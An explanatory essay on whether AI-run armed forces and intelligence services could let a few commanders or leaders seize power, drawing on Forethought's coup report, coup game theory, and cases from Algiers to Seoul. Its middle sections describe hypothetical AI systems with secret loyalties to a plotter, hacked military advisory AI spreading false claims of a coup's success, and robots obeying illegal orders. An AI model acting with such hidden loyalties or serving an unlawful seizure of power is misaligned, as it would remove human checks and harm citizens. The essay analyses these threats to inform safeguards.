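# How AI-operated armed forces and intelligence services could let a few commanders seize power

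## The claim and the terms it uses

A military coup needs many people. Officers pass down the orders, soldiers drive the vehicles and hold the buildings, and the rest of the army has to stay in its barracks. Any of these people can refuse, and if enough do, the coup fails. Since the early 2010s, a number of writers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could remove this obstacle, because machines may not refuse illegal orders. If machines do the fighting and guarding, and AI systems do the surveillance for which an intelligence service now employs thousands, a few commanders, or even one, might seize a state without persuading anyone else to take part.

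Whether AI-operated forces would let a few commanders seize power depends largely on how the machines handle orders and how many people are needed to run them. A robot might carry out every order from a general, or it might check each order against the law first. An army whose drones need thousands of technicians still has thousands of people who can refuse.

### Coups, commanders and machines

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state apparatus, who use force or threaten it. Chile's coup of September 1973 fits exactly: the heads of the armed services overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, and a junta under General Augusto Pinochet took his place. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who make the fullest published case for the claim about AI in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between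 1950 and 2010. (Forethought is a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI.)

In a self-coup, a sitting head of government seizes unlawful powers. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, carried one out in April 1992, when he dissolved the Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's support. Davidson and his co-authors call this an "executive coup" and treat it as the most extreme form of backsliding, in which a leader removes the checks on his power from within the political system.

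A commander is an officer or agency head with legal authority over armed units or an intelligence service. One example is Robert Brovdi, the subject of TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*, who has led Ukraine's drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, since June 2025. Commanders belong to a chain of command, the ranked line through which lawful military orders pass. In the United States it runs from the president to the secretary of defense, then to a combatant commander (the officer responsible for American forces in a region such as Europe, or for a function such as cyber operations), and on down to individual units. Officers who attempt a coup break this chain near the top by giving orders that nobody above them approved, and everyone below them has to decide whether to pass those orders on.

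An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Ukrainian investigators believe they found one in July 2026, according to a TechRadar article that cites *The New York Times*. They say a Russian Molniya drone with an onboard computer and no radio antenna chose its own final target and killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. The American Predator and Reaper drones fall outside the definition because a remote operator makes the targeting decision.

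In an AI-operated force, machines under AI control do most of the fighting, guarding or policing. A brigade of patrol robots that guarded a capital's ministries, supported by a handful of technicians, would qualify. A drone branch might not, because pilots on the ground may still fly its aircraft. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei described the drone warfare in Ukraine as not yet fully autonomous. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude.

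### Legal authority and practical control

Legal authority over a force is the right, under a constitution or statute, to give it orders. Practical control is the ability to make it act. Among human soldiers, how far the two coincide depends on whether subordinates obey. A president may have the legal right to dismiss a general, but the regiments may still obey the general. Likewise, a general who formally commands a division may order a coup and find that no battalion leaves its base.

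An AI-operated force has few subordinates who could decide whose orders to follow. Practical control belongs to whoever can get the command software, the programs that authenticate orders, assign tasks and pass them to weapons, to accept an order. That person is the lawful commander if the software is sound, but a flaw or a stolen credential could give control to a contractor's engineer or a foreign intruder with no legal authority. The lawful commander also gains power even when the software works as designed, because a properly signed order with an illegal purpose no longer has to go through a colonel who might refuse it.

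### Which commanders

The chief of an armed service runs an army, navy or air force. American service chiefs have a large say in what their service buys and how it trains, which would include the software in its robots, but they do not direct operations. Heads of combatant commands do, and the US Senate's armed services committee wants to create another such command, focused on robot warfare. Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, reported in June that a four-star general would lead it if the committee's version of the annual defense bill became law. That would put one officer in charge of a command built around machines from the start.

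The commander of a capital's garrison has far fewer troops, but they are close to the parliament, the ministries and the broadcasters. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for a coup where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Directors of intelligence services often have little armed force, but they know which officers are discontented and who has been meeting whom. A director working with plotters can keep the government from learning of the plot. If the director's analysts are AI systems, there are fewer employees who might notice and report it.

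A head of state starts from a stronger position than any of these people. In many countries the head of state is already commander-in-chief by law, so a demand that military AI obey the head of state can pass for ordinary constitutional practice. A commander has authority over only part of the forces, and would have to overcome superiors who can countermand his orders, dismiss him or cut off his access to the software.

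The chief executive of an AI company has no place in that chain. Amodei, who holds such a job, writes that AI companies mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what an AI-run autocracy would need would be illegal for them to build, or at least exceedingly suspicious. But an executive can influence the software before any army buys it, which suggests a hidden route to power through software that secretly serves its maker. A commander would more naturally act openly, through orders that look valid.

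Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name military officials among the most likely perpetrators, alongside heads of state and the leaders of AI projects, but they write mostly about the politicians and executives. Officers plot the coup in only one of their report's eight invented scenarios, and they do it by hacking an AI system that the army relies on for advice, not by commanding robots. They use the system to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already happened. The claim about commanders in particular is therefore an extension of a general argument, and nobody has worked it out in the same detail.

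### The Forethought argument

The general argument starts from the old observation that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers supply their force, civil servants carry out their decisions, and workers pay for both. AI that could replace these people would end that dependence. Davidson and his co-authors identify three things that would raise the risk of a coup.

Leaders of an institution could replace its staff with AI systems that have a singular loyalty, meaning the systems are openly designed to obey one person or small group above the law or the institution. Someone, most likely an executive at a leading AI project, could also give a system a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the person or institution it appears to serve. A government or army could then adopt the system without detecting that loyalty. Finally, a few people could gain exclusive access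 to AI that is far better than everyone else's at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

Each of these makes the others easier. A head of state with a private and very capable AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and whether the systems already there were loyal enough to back a coup. A company executive whose AI workforce answers only to him could order it to hide a loyalty in the next generation of models, with no human engineer there to object.

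The report then describes four routes by which military AI could bring about a coup. They differ in how control relates to authority. In the first, a flawed command structure gives undue weight to the orders of one person who already has standing in the chain of command. In the second, the AI is secretly loyal to someone who may have no such standing. In the third, hackers take control from the people who lawfully hold it. In the fourth, someone with exclusive access to very capable AI bypasses the existing army by secretly designing and building a new force, too fast for anyone to react. Only this route could work without the state having deployed military AI first. A serving commander is best placed to exploit a flawed command structure, though Davidson and his co-authors also imagine a senior officer who abuses procurement to build a personal guard.

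All of this assumes AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, as Davidson and his co-authors repeatedly acknowledge. The systems would surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and could also do physical work, including controlling robots that fully replace soldiers. According to their report, many researchers and industry leaders thought this plausible within five or ten years. The risks from singular and secret loyalties also depend on governments and armies deploying such systems. The argument does not require a fully automated army, an autocratic state or a single dominant AI company, though a single company would increase the risk. It also does not require a solution to the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

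The conclusion that the risk is "alarmingly high" depends on the premise about capability. The support for that conclusion consists of mechanisms and hypothetical scenarios, because nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind. A reader who doubts the premise can still accept a smaller claim, that each job a machine takes over from a soldier or an analyst removes one person who might have refused. How many such people a country can lose before refusal stops working is an empirical question, and it could be answered before superhuman AI exists. The safeguards that Forethought recommends, including AI that follows the law and divided control over weapons, address this smaller risk as well as the larger one.

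### Earlier and later versions

The worry is older than the current generation of AI. Daniel Suarez (2013), a techno-thriller writer, raised it in *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot*, a talk he gave at the TEDGlobal conference in June. In his account, armor and castles were expensive around 1400, and the few who could afford them dominated everyone else. Gunpowder then made the number of soldiers matter more than their equipment. Rulers who needed mass armies had to share power with the people who filled them, and representative government began to form. Autonomous weapons need very few people, so they might reverse "a five-century trend toward democracy" (Amara transcript).

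This account of history is too simple, because the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany also relied on mass armies and shared power with nobody. A ruler's need for soldiers is at best one condition of democracy among several. Suarez made a stronger argument about why the human operator might disappear. He pointed to two automatic sniper stations on the border between the Koreas that could already identify a person and fire without help. A human still made the decision only because someone had chosen to keep it that way. Pressure to abandon that choice came from the quantity of drone video (71 hours from the American fleet in 2004, 300,000 in 2011), from jamming that cuts the link to the pilot, and from the appeal of an attack that nobody can trace.

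Suarez spoke of power in general, while participants in older debates on internet forums discussed coups specifically. Some argued that American soldiers would not launch a coup, but that robots in their place would carry out the order. Skeptics answered that the president does not directly control the military, that such a conspiracy would have to last for decades, and that robots would depend on people until there was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks. Without it, they said, nobody could direct large groups of military robots. Forethought's report mainly considers what could happen once such AI exists, rather than refuting the skeptics' point about it.

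Amodei brought the argument into national politics in early 2026. In a January essay, he wrote that his main fear about fully autonomous weapons was too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without needing any other human to cooperate. He repeated the argument soon afterwards, while Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that, in wording PPC Land quotes, "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or to cut ties with it. The same article quotes Amodei telling *The New York Times* that constitutional protections in the military depend on "humans who would, we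 hope, disobey illegal orders", and that fully autonomous weapons might not preserve those protections.

In March 2026 Business Today reported Amodei's warning that a very small group, or even a single leader, could control an army of ten million autonomous drones. PPC Land traces the figure to an interview with CBS News. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Amodei says that nobody has solved the "basic unpredictability" of AI models, and that nobody has worked out how to oversee a large drone army with no human soldiers in it to decide whom to shoot. The first concern counts somewhat against the second, since an unpredictable drone army would also be a poor tool for a plotter. Amodei was a party to a dispute when he spoke, though he had published the same fear in January. DroneXL (2026) compared the warning with a Chinese military demonstration in which one operator directed 200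 drones. At that ratio ten million drones would need 50,000 operators, so the scenario assumes that each operator could eventually direct far more.

There is a serious argument that automation could instead make an officers' coup harder than it has ever been. Such coups have relied on soldiers who follow their own colonel against the government, out of personal loyalty or habit, or because nobody has told them what is going on. If engineers can build machines that accept orders only from lawful authority, a rebellious general could not win their loyalty or deceive them by calling a troop movement an exercise. But this protection depends on who counts as lawful authority. If the president's orders always authenticate, the machines would not stop a president from using them to hold power illegally, so a country might protect itself from its commanders by exposing itself to this kind of self-coup.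 In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes robots into service amid rising tension with a rival power. The robots follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has specified which prevails when the two conflict.

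## How the cooperation of soldiers decides coups

When the president and the generals disagree during a coup, the officers of a human battalion decide whose orders it will follow, often within hours and on bad information. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers mostly try to work out which side will win, so that they can be on it. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and his dataset of 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000.

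Singh's account conflicts with two older views, as a review in War on the Rocks points out. One treats a coup as a battle that the stronger force wins, and the other as a violent election in which officers back the faction they prefer. In his account, officers may have preferences, but they don't want to shoot at soldiers of their own army, and picking the losing side can mean prison or death. Each officer therefore does best by doing what the others do. Game theorists call this a coordination game. An everyday example is choosing which side of the road to drive on, since either side is fine as long as everyone picks the same one.

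In Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, described how a coup succeeds. Officers may despise the government beforehand, but each expects the others to defend it, and even colleagues who share his opinion of the president would arrest him if he moved alone. The plotters have to convince them all that the coup has already won. So they take the radio station and announce that the senior generals support them and the old government has fallen. They keep the claim believable by not pretending that the whole country supports them, and troops outside the ministries make it more believable still. If no general goes on the air to deny the announcement and no shooting starts, officers who were waiting to see take that as evidence that the coup has won and join the new rulers. Civilians who think all the guns are on one side have little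 reason to resist.

Plotters of high enough rank can gather the top officers in a conference room, announce that everyone present has agreed to a coup, and watch whether anyone objects. Each officer may be privately appalled, but he can't find out whether the others are without speaking first.

### A game with two colonels

A simple game shows how an army can end up backing a coup that its officers don't want. Two colonels command the only two regiments near the capital, and both prefer the government. If both back it, each gets 3 points. If both back the coup, each gets 2, because they keep their careers but serve rulers they like less. If they split, their regiments fight and each colonel gets −10. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not Singh's.

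| First colonel's payoff | Second colonel backs the government | Second colonel backs the coup |
|---|---|---|
| First colonel backs the government | 3 | −10 |
| First colonel backs the coup | −10 | 2 |

When both colonels are on the same side, neither gains by switching alone, so both outcomes are stable, including the one they both like less. A colonel's choice depends on how likely he thinks it is that the other will back the coup, a probability called q here. Backing the coup is worth 2q − 10(1 − q) = 12q − 10 on average, and backing the government is worth 3(1 − q) − 10q = 3 − 13q. The two are equal when q is 13/25, so a colonel who puts the chance above 52% will back a coup he opposes. A radio broadcast can therefore get him to back the coup by raising q above that level, without changing his politics.

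Real colonels can also keep their regiments in barracks. Suppose this is worth 0 to a colonel whatever happens, and ignore for a moment the chance that the other colonel stays in too. He now joins the coup only if q is above 10/12, about 83%, and defends the government only if q is below 3/13, about 23%. In between, he stays in barracks. Plotters with their own battalion in the capital rarely need to get him to 83%, because if both colonels stay in barracks, nobody is left to oppose that battalion. Raising a loyal officer's doubts from almost nothing to one in four is much easier than recruiting him.

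Soldiers act on what they expect other soldiers to do because they fear ending up on the losing side. A robot without that fear would carry out any order it accepted, whatever it expected other robots to do. A plotter would not need to convince such robots that the coup would succeed, though he would still need to convince human officers elsewhere in the army.

### Generals, colonels and sergeants

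The plotters' rank affects how easily they can make other soldiers expect the coup to succeed. Singh divides coups by whether they start at the top, in the middle or at the bottom of the army. Generals can call meetings, give orders that look routine and speak for the whole force. Colonels and majors command the troops that do the fighting but can't claim to speak for everyone, so they have to move fast with their own units and hope the rest of the army takes them for the winners. Junior officers and enlisted soldiers have neither advantage and usually have to seize weapons and a transmitter against their superiors' will. According to a review in Australian Outlook, the plotters' rank correlates highly with their success, with generals having the best odds and the lower ranks the worst.

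Most of Singh's case studies come from Ghana, so differences between countries can't explain the differences between those cases. Singh classes Ghana's 1978 coup as one from the top. General Ignatius Acheampong's fellow officers made him resign without a fight. Acheampong had taken power in 1972, as a colonel, while the prime minister was in London. Two of the coup attempts from the bottom came about three weeks apart in 1979. In May a young air force officer, Jerry Rawlings, led a mutiny that failed. His trial made him famous in the ranks, and on 4 June soldiers freed him from jail and got him to the radio station. Coups from the bottom are less likely to succeed, but this one did, after a day of fighting.

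### How often coups succeed

Roughly half of all coup attempts fail. Most researchers now use the dataset that Powell and Thyne introduced in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). It counts overt attempts by state insiders to unseat the sitting executive, and treats an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The edition used in *Coups and regimes* lists 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. Attempts in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin in late 2025 and in Niger in August 2026 bring the total to about 495. Powell and Thyne have entered the Niger case only tentatively and warn that a larger update will bring substantial revisions.

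Africa accounts for almost half of all coup attempts. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) lists 111 successful coups there and 112 "coup attempts". The 112 must be failed attempts, since an earlier edition listed 220 African attempts, of which 109 succeeded. Outside Africa, all 13 attempts in Venezuela failed, while nine of Haiti's 13 succeeded. Coups are rare, with about one attempt for every 25 of the more than 12,000 country-years since 1950.

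Coup attempts have become less frequent since the late 1960s, but it is less clear whether they now succeed more often. Africa in Fact's *Why coups persist in Africa* reports that they do, and allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counted 11 successful African takeovers and five failures between 2020 and December 2025. That is a 69% success rate, but the sample is small. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, at least 11 of 16 would succeed about one time in ten.

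Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. The success rate of coups then reflects how much risk plotters will accept, and we can learn little from it about the governments they attack. If he is right, automation that made coups easier might lead to more attempts while the success rate stayed close to one-half.

The figures also leave out plots that failed because somebody refused to join. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, tries to include them. It lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, of which 281 are conspiracies that never reached the stage of an attempt. The true number of conspiracies must be higher, because a plot that collapses after a couple of private conversations leaves no record. Powell and Thyne's definition also doesn't cover self-coups. Davidson adds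 that coups are very rare in robust democracies, so a success rate of one-half is weak evidence about how a coup in Washington or Paris would turn out.

### Algiers and Moscow

On the night of 21–22 April 1961, four retired generals led by Maurice Challe, a former commander of the French forces in Algeria, attempted a coup against the French government to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up the colony. Foreign Legion paratroopers took control of Algiers within hours. Other elite regiments joined them, and many senior officers waited to see what would happen.

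But most French soldiers in Algeria were conscripts who wanted to go home. On the evening of 23 April, de Gaulle, in uniform, spoke on television and radio and forbade every French citizen, and soldiers above all, to carry out the plotters' orders. Conscripts heard him on transistor radios in their barracks. Many then refused to obey officers who favored the coup, and some obstructed supplies and communications. Air force pilots flew transport planes out of Algeria, which made it harder for the paratroopers to reach mainland France. Challe surrendered on 26 April.

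De Gaulle told soldiers their duty in a broadcast speech, so they also knew that everyone else had heard it. Game theorists call it common knowledge when everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Singh borrowed the idea from Michael Chwe's work, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Governments can use broadcasts to create common knowledge, just as plotters can. The conscripts' behavior doesn't fit perfectly with the theory that soldiers mainly try to side with the winner, because many of them disliked the war and the coup before they had any idea who was winning.

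The plotters in Moscow in 1991 held almost every post that a coup could need. On 19 August the Soviet vice-president, the defense minister, the interior minister, the head of the KGB (the security service) and others declared a state of emergency. They confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea and sent tanks into the capital. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank outside the republic's parliament and denounced them. State television showed this on the evening news. At the plotters' press conference, the vice-president's hands shook. An officer who had watched both would have had no reason to think the coup had already succeeded.

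During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, some tank crews went over to Yeltsin. The plotters needed Alpha, an elite KGB unit, to storm the parliament on the night of the 20th–21st, but its officers saw the crowd outside and did not attack. By then the commander of the air force opposed the coup and the commander of the airborne troops was hedging. The defense minister ordered the army out of the city the next day. Three young men had died in a clash with armored vehicles, but no army unit had fought the plotters. The coup failed because the plotters couldn't find a unit willing to storm the parliament.

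### Seoul, December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol was already South Korea's president when he declared martial law on 3 December 2024, so his attempt was a self-coup. In a televised address at about 10:30 p.m., he said he was protecting the country from "anti-state forces". A military decree then banned political activity, including the National Assembly's. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of the 300 members could get into the chamber and vote.

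Police closed the gates, and some lawmakers, including the speaker, climbed the fence. Special forces soldiers came by helicopter, but an officer at the Capital Defense Command delayed their clearance to enter restricted airspace because nobody had explained the flight to him. The soldiers landed more than an hour after the declaration. They broke windows and got into the main building, where parliamentary staff had piled furniture against the doors. They had more than enough weapons to clear the chamber, but the confrontation went no further than shoving, and nobody opened fire. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members present voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it a few hours later.

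Later testimony explained some of the slowness. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the army's Special Warfare Command, said that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, and that he had not obeyed. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that his superior had told him to bring lawmakers out, and that he himself had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers. Officers who fear prosecution have a reason to describe hesitation as principle, so their accounts of their motives deserve some suspicion, but the troops clearly did move slowly.

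That night these officers asked questions, waited, or did part of what their superiors wanted, and none of them announced a refusal. From a distance, a commander can't easily tell this from ordinary confusion, which makes it much safer than open disobedience. It also suits an officer who doesn't yet know who will win.

Hong Jang-won, the first deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, did more than delay. He said that Yoon phoned him soon after the declaration, told him to round people up, and instructed him to help the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the military's internal security agency. Its commander then read him a list of people to locate, including the speaker and the leaders of both main parties. Hong gave no help, and on 6 December he told the Assembly's intelligence committee what he had heard. To impeach Yoon, his opponents needed votes from his own party, whose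 leader was on the list. A first vote failed on 7 December because most of the party boycotted it. A second passed a week later with 204 votes.

Prosecutors also charged Yoon in November 2025 over military drone flights to Pyongyang in October 2024. They say he meant to provoke North Korea into retaliating, which would give him a pretext for martial law. Yoon denied this. If the charge is right, that part of the plan needed very few people, and the crews who launched the drones did not have to know what the flights were for. The operation at the Assembly needed hundreds of people, who could see what they were doing.

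The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. The court said the Assembly was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. In February 2026 a Seoul district court convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison.

### What soldiers say they would do

Three famous failures don't show how common refusal is, and surveys help only a little. The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty American troops between 13 and 30 June 2025. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80% of them understood their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even against orders. The researchers asked respondents when they would disobey a superior. According to OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025), they also described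 acts that American and international law prohibit, and asked which were so obviously unlawful that a soldier would have to disobey.

These questions test whether soldiers recognize a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that any ordinary soldier would see is illegal. They can't test what a soldier would do with an officer shouting at him, which the lab's director, Charli Carpenter, calls "a murkier question" in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. Coup orders are also less obviously unlawful than the textbook cases. "Guard the television station" is a normal order for a platoon. The soldiers in Moscow and Seoul obeyed orders to enter the city and surround a building, but balked at attacking a crowd or dragging out legislators.

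In Singh's theory, soldiers in a coup act on what they expect other soldiers to do, so a survey of their private views may not predict their behavior. An army in which 80% would like to refuse can still obey if each soldier believes he is in the minority. Publishing the survey results may help a little, because soldiers would learn what the others think. Fear of prosecution may also help. Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025) notes that Senator Elissa Slotkin had heard from serving troops worried about their own liability in operations such as those in the Caribbean. In the colonels' game, a credible threat of trial lowers the payoff for joining a coup that fails, and it may lower the payoff for joining one that succeeds if the new rulers might not last.

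### How few soldiers a coup needs

Soldiers' reluctance quite often fails to stop coups, though the claim that AI could let a few commanders seize power assumes that it does stop them. In September 2021 several hundred elite soldiers under Colonel Mamady Doumbouya overthrew President Alpha Condé of Guinea, according to Africa in Fact's *Instability in Africa's coup belt*. In Madagascar in October 2025 one elite unit, CAPSAT, removed the president during a mass uprising. Soldiers have also helped sitting presidents. When Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament in July 2021, army vehicles blocked its gates.

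Some of these soldiers presumably thought they were doing the right thing, and many civilians agreed. In Afrobarometer surveys of 39 African countries between 2021 and 2023, 54% of respondents said it was legitimate for the army to take control when elected leaders abuse their power, although two-thirds rejected military rule as a system. If a colonel can find a few hundred willing soldiers, robots would give him little extra help in the first hours of a coup.

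The outcome of a coup attempt depends on the units that were not part of the plot. On 7 December 2025, plotters in Benin attacked the president's residence and announced on state television that he had fallen. Loyalist forces moved against them with Nigerian air support and French intelligence assistance, and International IDEA's *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations* (2025) records that they regained control the same day. The plotters' broadcast was much like those in successful coups, but the attempt failed because other soldiers were willing to use force against them.

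Davidson argues that if two-thirds of an army oppose a coup and know that they all do, a plotter with the remaining third will lose. If they don't know it, the plotter might win with a tenth of the army. He thinks the same would hold for machines. If 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough. Designing these systems to do nothing in a crisis could therefore help a plotter, even though it sounds cautious, just as inaction lets a single battalion win in the colonels' game.

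Niger's ruler, General Abdourahamane Tiani, survived a coup attempt on the night of 28–29 August 2026. The Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup* (2026) attributes this to his reliance on Russia's Africa Corps, which helped him suppress plotters from within his own military. Foreign troops have less reason to guess which side will win and join it, since their careers don't depend on which Nigerien officers end up in charge. An AI-operated force could protect a ruler in a similar way without a foreign patron. Niger is only one case, though, and Tiani had himself taken power in a coup in 2023.

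### Active help, silence and non-intervention

Plotters need active help from people who will occupy buildings, make arrests and, if necessary, shoot. A few people can be enough, but plotters can't do without them entirely. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed in his 1962 attempt because he lacked military backing. The helpers must also be willing to use force when ordered to. During the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Active help is the kind of cooperation that armed robots could replace most directly.

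Before a coup, plotters need everyone who knows about the plot or notices odd troop movements to keep quiet. During it, they need senior people not to go on the air and deny that it has succeeded. A single person can break the silence, and the damage depends on who that person is and who is listening. Using machines reduces the number of people who have to keep quiet, but it does not stop a leader from broadcasting against the coup, as de Gaulle did during the 1961 Algiers putsch.

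Non-intervention involves by far the most people, because it has to come from every armed unit that could reach the capital in time. It also requires the least of each person. An officer who stays in barracks has broken no oath he will have to answer for, and he can tell either side that he was awaiting orders. Governments that fear coups keep several armed forces under separate commands, partly so that one will be ready to intervene. Automation would help a plotter here only if it extended to the forces he does not command, or gave him enough machines to defeat them. If an army had automated only the garrison of its capital, a plotter would still have to worry about human tank crews an hour's drive away, just as Challe had to worry about his conscripts.

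## How many people a commander of autonomous forces still needs

A general who replaced his soldiers with robots would still need people to launch the machines, charge them, repair them and fix their software. Any of these people could refuse to help or could warn the government. Amodei's fear of too few "fingers on the button" assumes that the number of people needed could fall close to one. The armies fighting in Ukraine, which have gone further with drones than any others, still need far more people than that.

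### Operators and technicians

The operator ratio is the number of people it takes to run a given number of uncrewed systems. With one operator per machine, a ratio of 1:1, a commander with 10,000 machines needs 10,000 operators at work at any moment, roughly the strength of an army division. At 1:100 the commander needs 100, and at 1:10,000 only one. Guarding a capital day and night would take three shifts, tripling each figure.

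The ratio also limits how much an operator can decide. In a half-hour mission, an operator with 100 machines can give each one 18 seconds of attention, which might be enough to approve a target that the software has found. With 10,000 machines, he has less than a fifth of a second for each. He can set the whole force a task, but he can't choose what each machine does, so a ratio of 1:10,000 is only possible with autonomous weapon systems.

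The force also needs technicians. No good public count of them seems to exist, so these figures are invented for illustration. One mechanic might look after 50 machines, so a force of 10,000 would need 200 mechanics. Charging and swapping batteries might take one person per 100 machines, and storing and loading munitions another, which adds 200 people. Communications and software might each need a staff of 50. That makes 500 people over all shifts, or one for every 20 machines.

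| Operator ratio | Operators on duty | Operators over three shifts | Support staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 | 30,500 |
| 1:100 | 100 | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| 1:10,000 | 1 | 3 | 500 | 503 |

Going from one operator per machine to one per 100 removes 29,700 jobs, and going from one per 100 to one per 10,000 removes only 297 more. Beyond that, better autonomy hardly reduces the number of people needed, because nearly everyone left is a technician. A commander who wanted to manage with a dozen people would need robots that charge, load and repair other robots. If one technician could support 1,000 machines instead of 20, the total at one operator per 10,000 machines would fall from 503 to 13.

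Automation has begun to reach this kind of work, though mostly in factories. Altman (2026) reported in November, in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*, that the company Machina had won a $9 million contract to prove that its robots can build LUCAS attack drones at remote sites. The contract pays only for a demonstration, and building a drone in a container is easier than finding out why one won't start after a patrol.

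### Who would raise the alarm

A simple model shows why these numbers matter. Suppose each person who learns of a planned coup independently refuses and raises the alarm with probability q. The plan then stays secret among n people with probability (1 − q)^n.

| People who know | q = 0.01 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 51% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | about 0% |

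Nobody knows the value of q, and it almost certainly differs between a palace guard and a conscript army. But even a small chance of refusal adds up quickly as more people are involved. If one person in 20 would talk, a plan known to 14 people is more likely than not to leak. At that rate, cutting the number who know from 100 to 10 makes secrecy about 100 times as likely, while cutting it from 10 to 3 makes it only about 1.4 times as likely.

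The number n covers only the people who know about the plan in advance, who are far fewer than the people on the payroll. A mechanic who charges patrol robots on the morning of a coup does the same work as the day before and doesn't need to know about the plan. If South Korean prosecutors are right about the drone flights to Pyongyang in 2024, the crews who launched them were in this position. Human soldiers can be kept unaware too, and plotters often tell them they are going on an exercise. Robots would therefore help less with secrecy than the headcounts suggest. They would help the plotters more once the coup had started, when human soldiers can work out what is happening and stop taking part.

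Technicians can also stop working in the days after a coup, and battery-powered robots run for hours, not weeks, before they need recharging. A commander might therefore need only three people to keep the plan secret on the night of the coup, but several hundred to keep working for him by the end of the week.

The assumption that people decide independently is weak. Plotters confide in people who owe them something or share their grievances, so q is lower for those people than for the army as a whole. Each of them also sees that nobody else has objected and may keep quiet for that reason, as the generals do in Davidson's conference room.

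Members of a unit also tend to share loyalties, which can make a secret much easier to keep in a large group. Suppose that in half of all units nobody would ever talk, and in the other half each person would talk with probability 0.10. The average q is still 0.05. The chance that three people all keep the secret stays at about 86%, but for 100 people it rises from 0.6% to 50%, because a plotter who happens to command a unit where nobody would talk can tell everyone in it. A large staff is a much weaker safeguard if its members all come from the same regiment, or owe their careers to the same general, than if they come from different services with different bosses. Robots that run identical software are the extreme case, since they would all accept an order or all reject it.

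The model also treats refusing and raising the alarm as a single act. In Seoul, Colonel Cho kept reinforcements away from the Assembly without announcing anything, which would count as silence in the model even though it helped defeat the self-coup. An alarm has to reach somebody willing to act on it, and a technician who reports the plot to a security service whose director is part of it only exposes himself.

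### What one operator runs today

*One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, August 2026) reported that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, had put one operator in charge of a whole bombing raid to save manpower. At five bombers per operator, 10,000 machines would need 2,000 operators on duty. DroneXL described a demonstration in China with 200 drones per operator, which would reduce the number to 50, but nobody was trying to jam or shoot down those drones.

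The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) explains how one operator can control several cargo drones. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with a click and flies each one by hand only in the last minutes. According to the ministry, one of the first battalions to use the system for supplies doubled its deliveries within a month, but the ministry doesn't say how many drones each operator controlled. The manual flying limits that number. If a flight takes 30 minutes and the operator must fly the last three by hand, one operator can handle at most ten drones, and only if they arrive three minutes apart.

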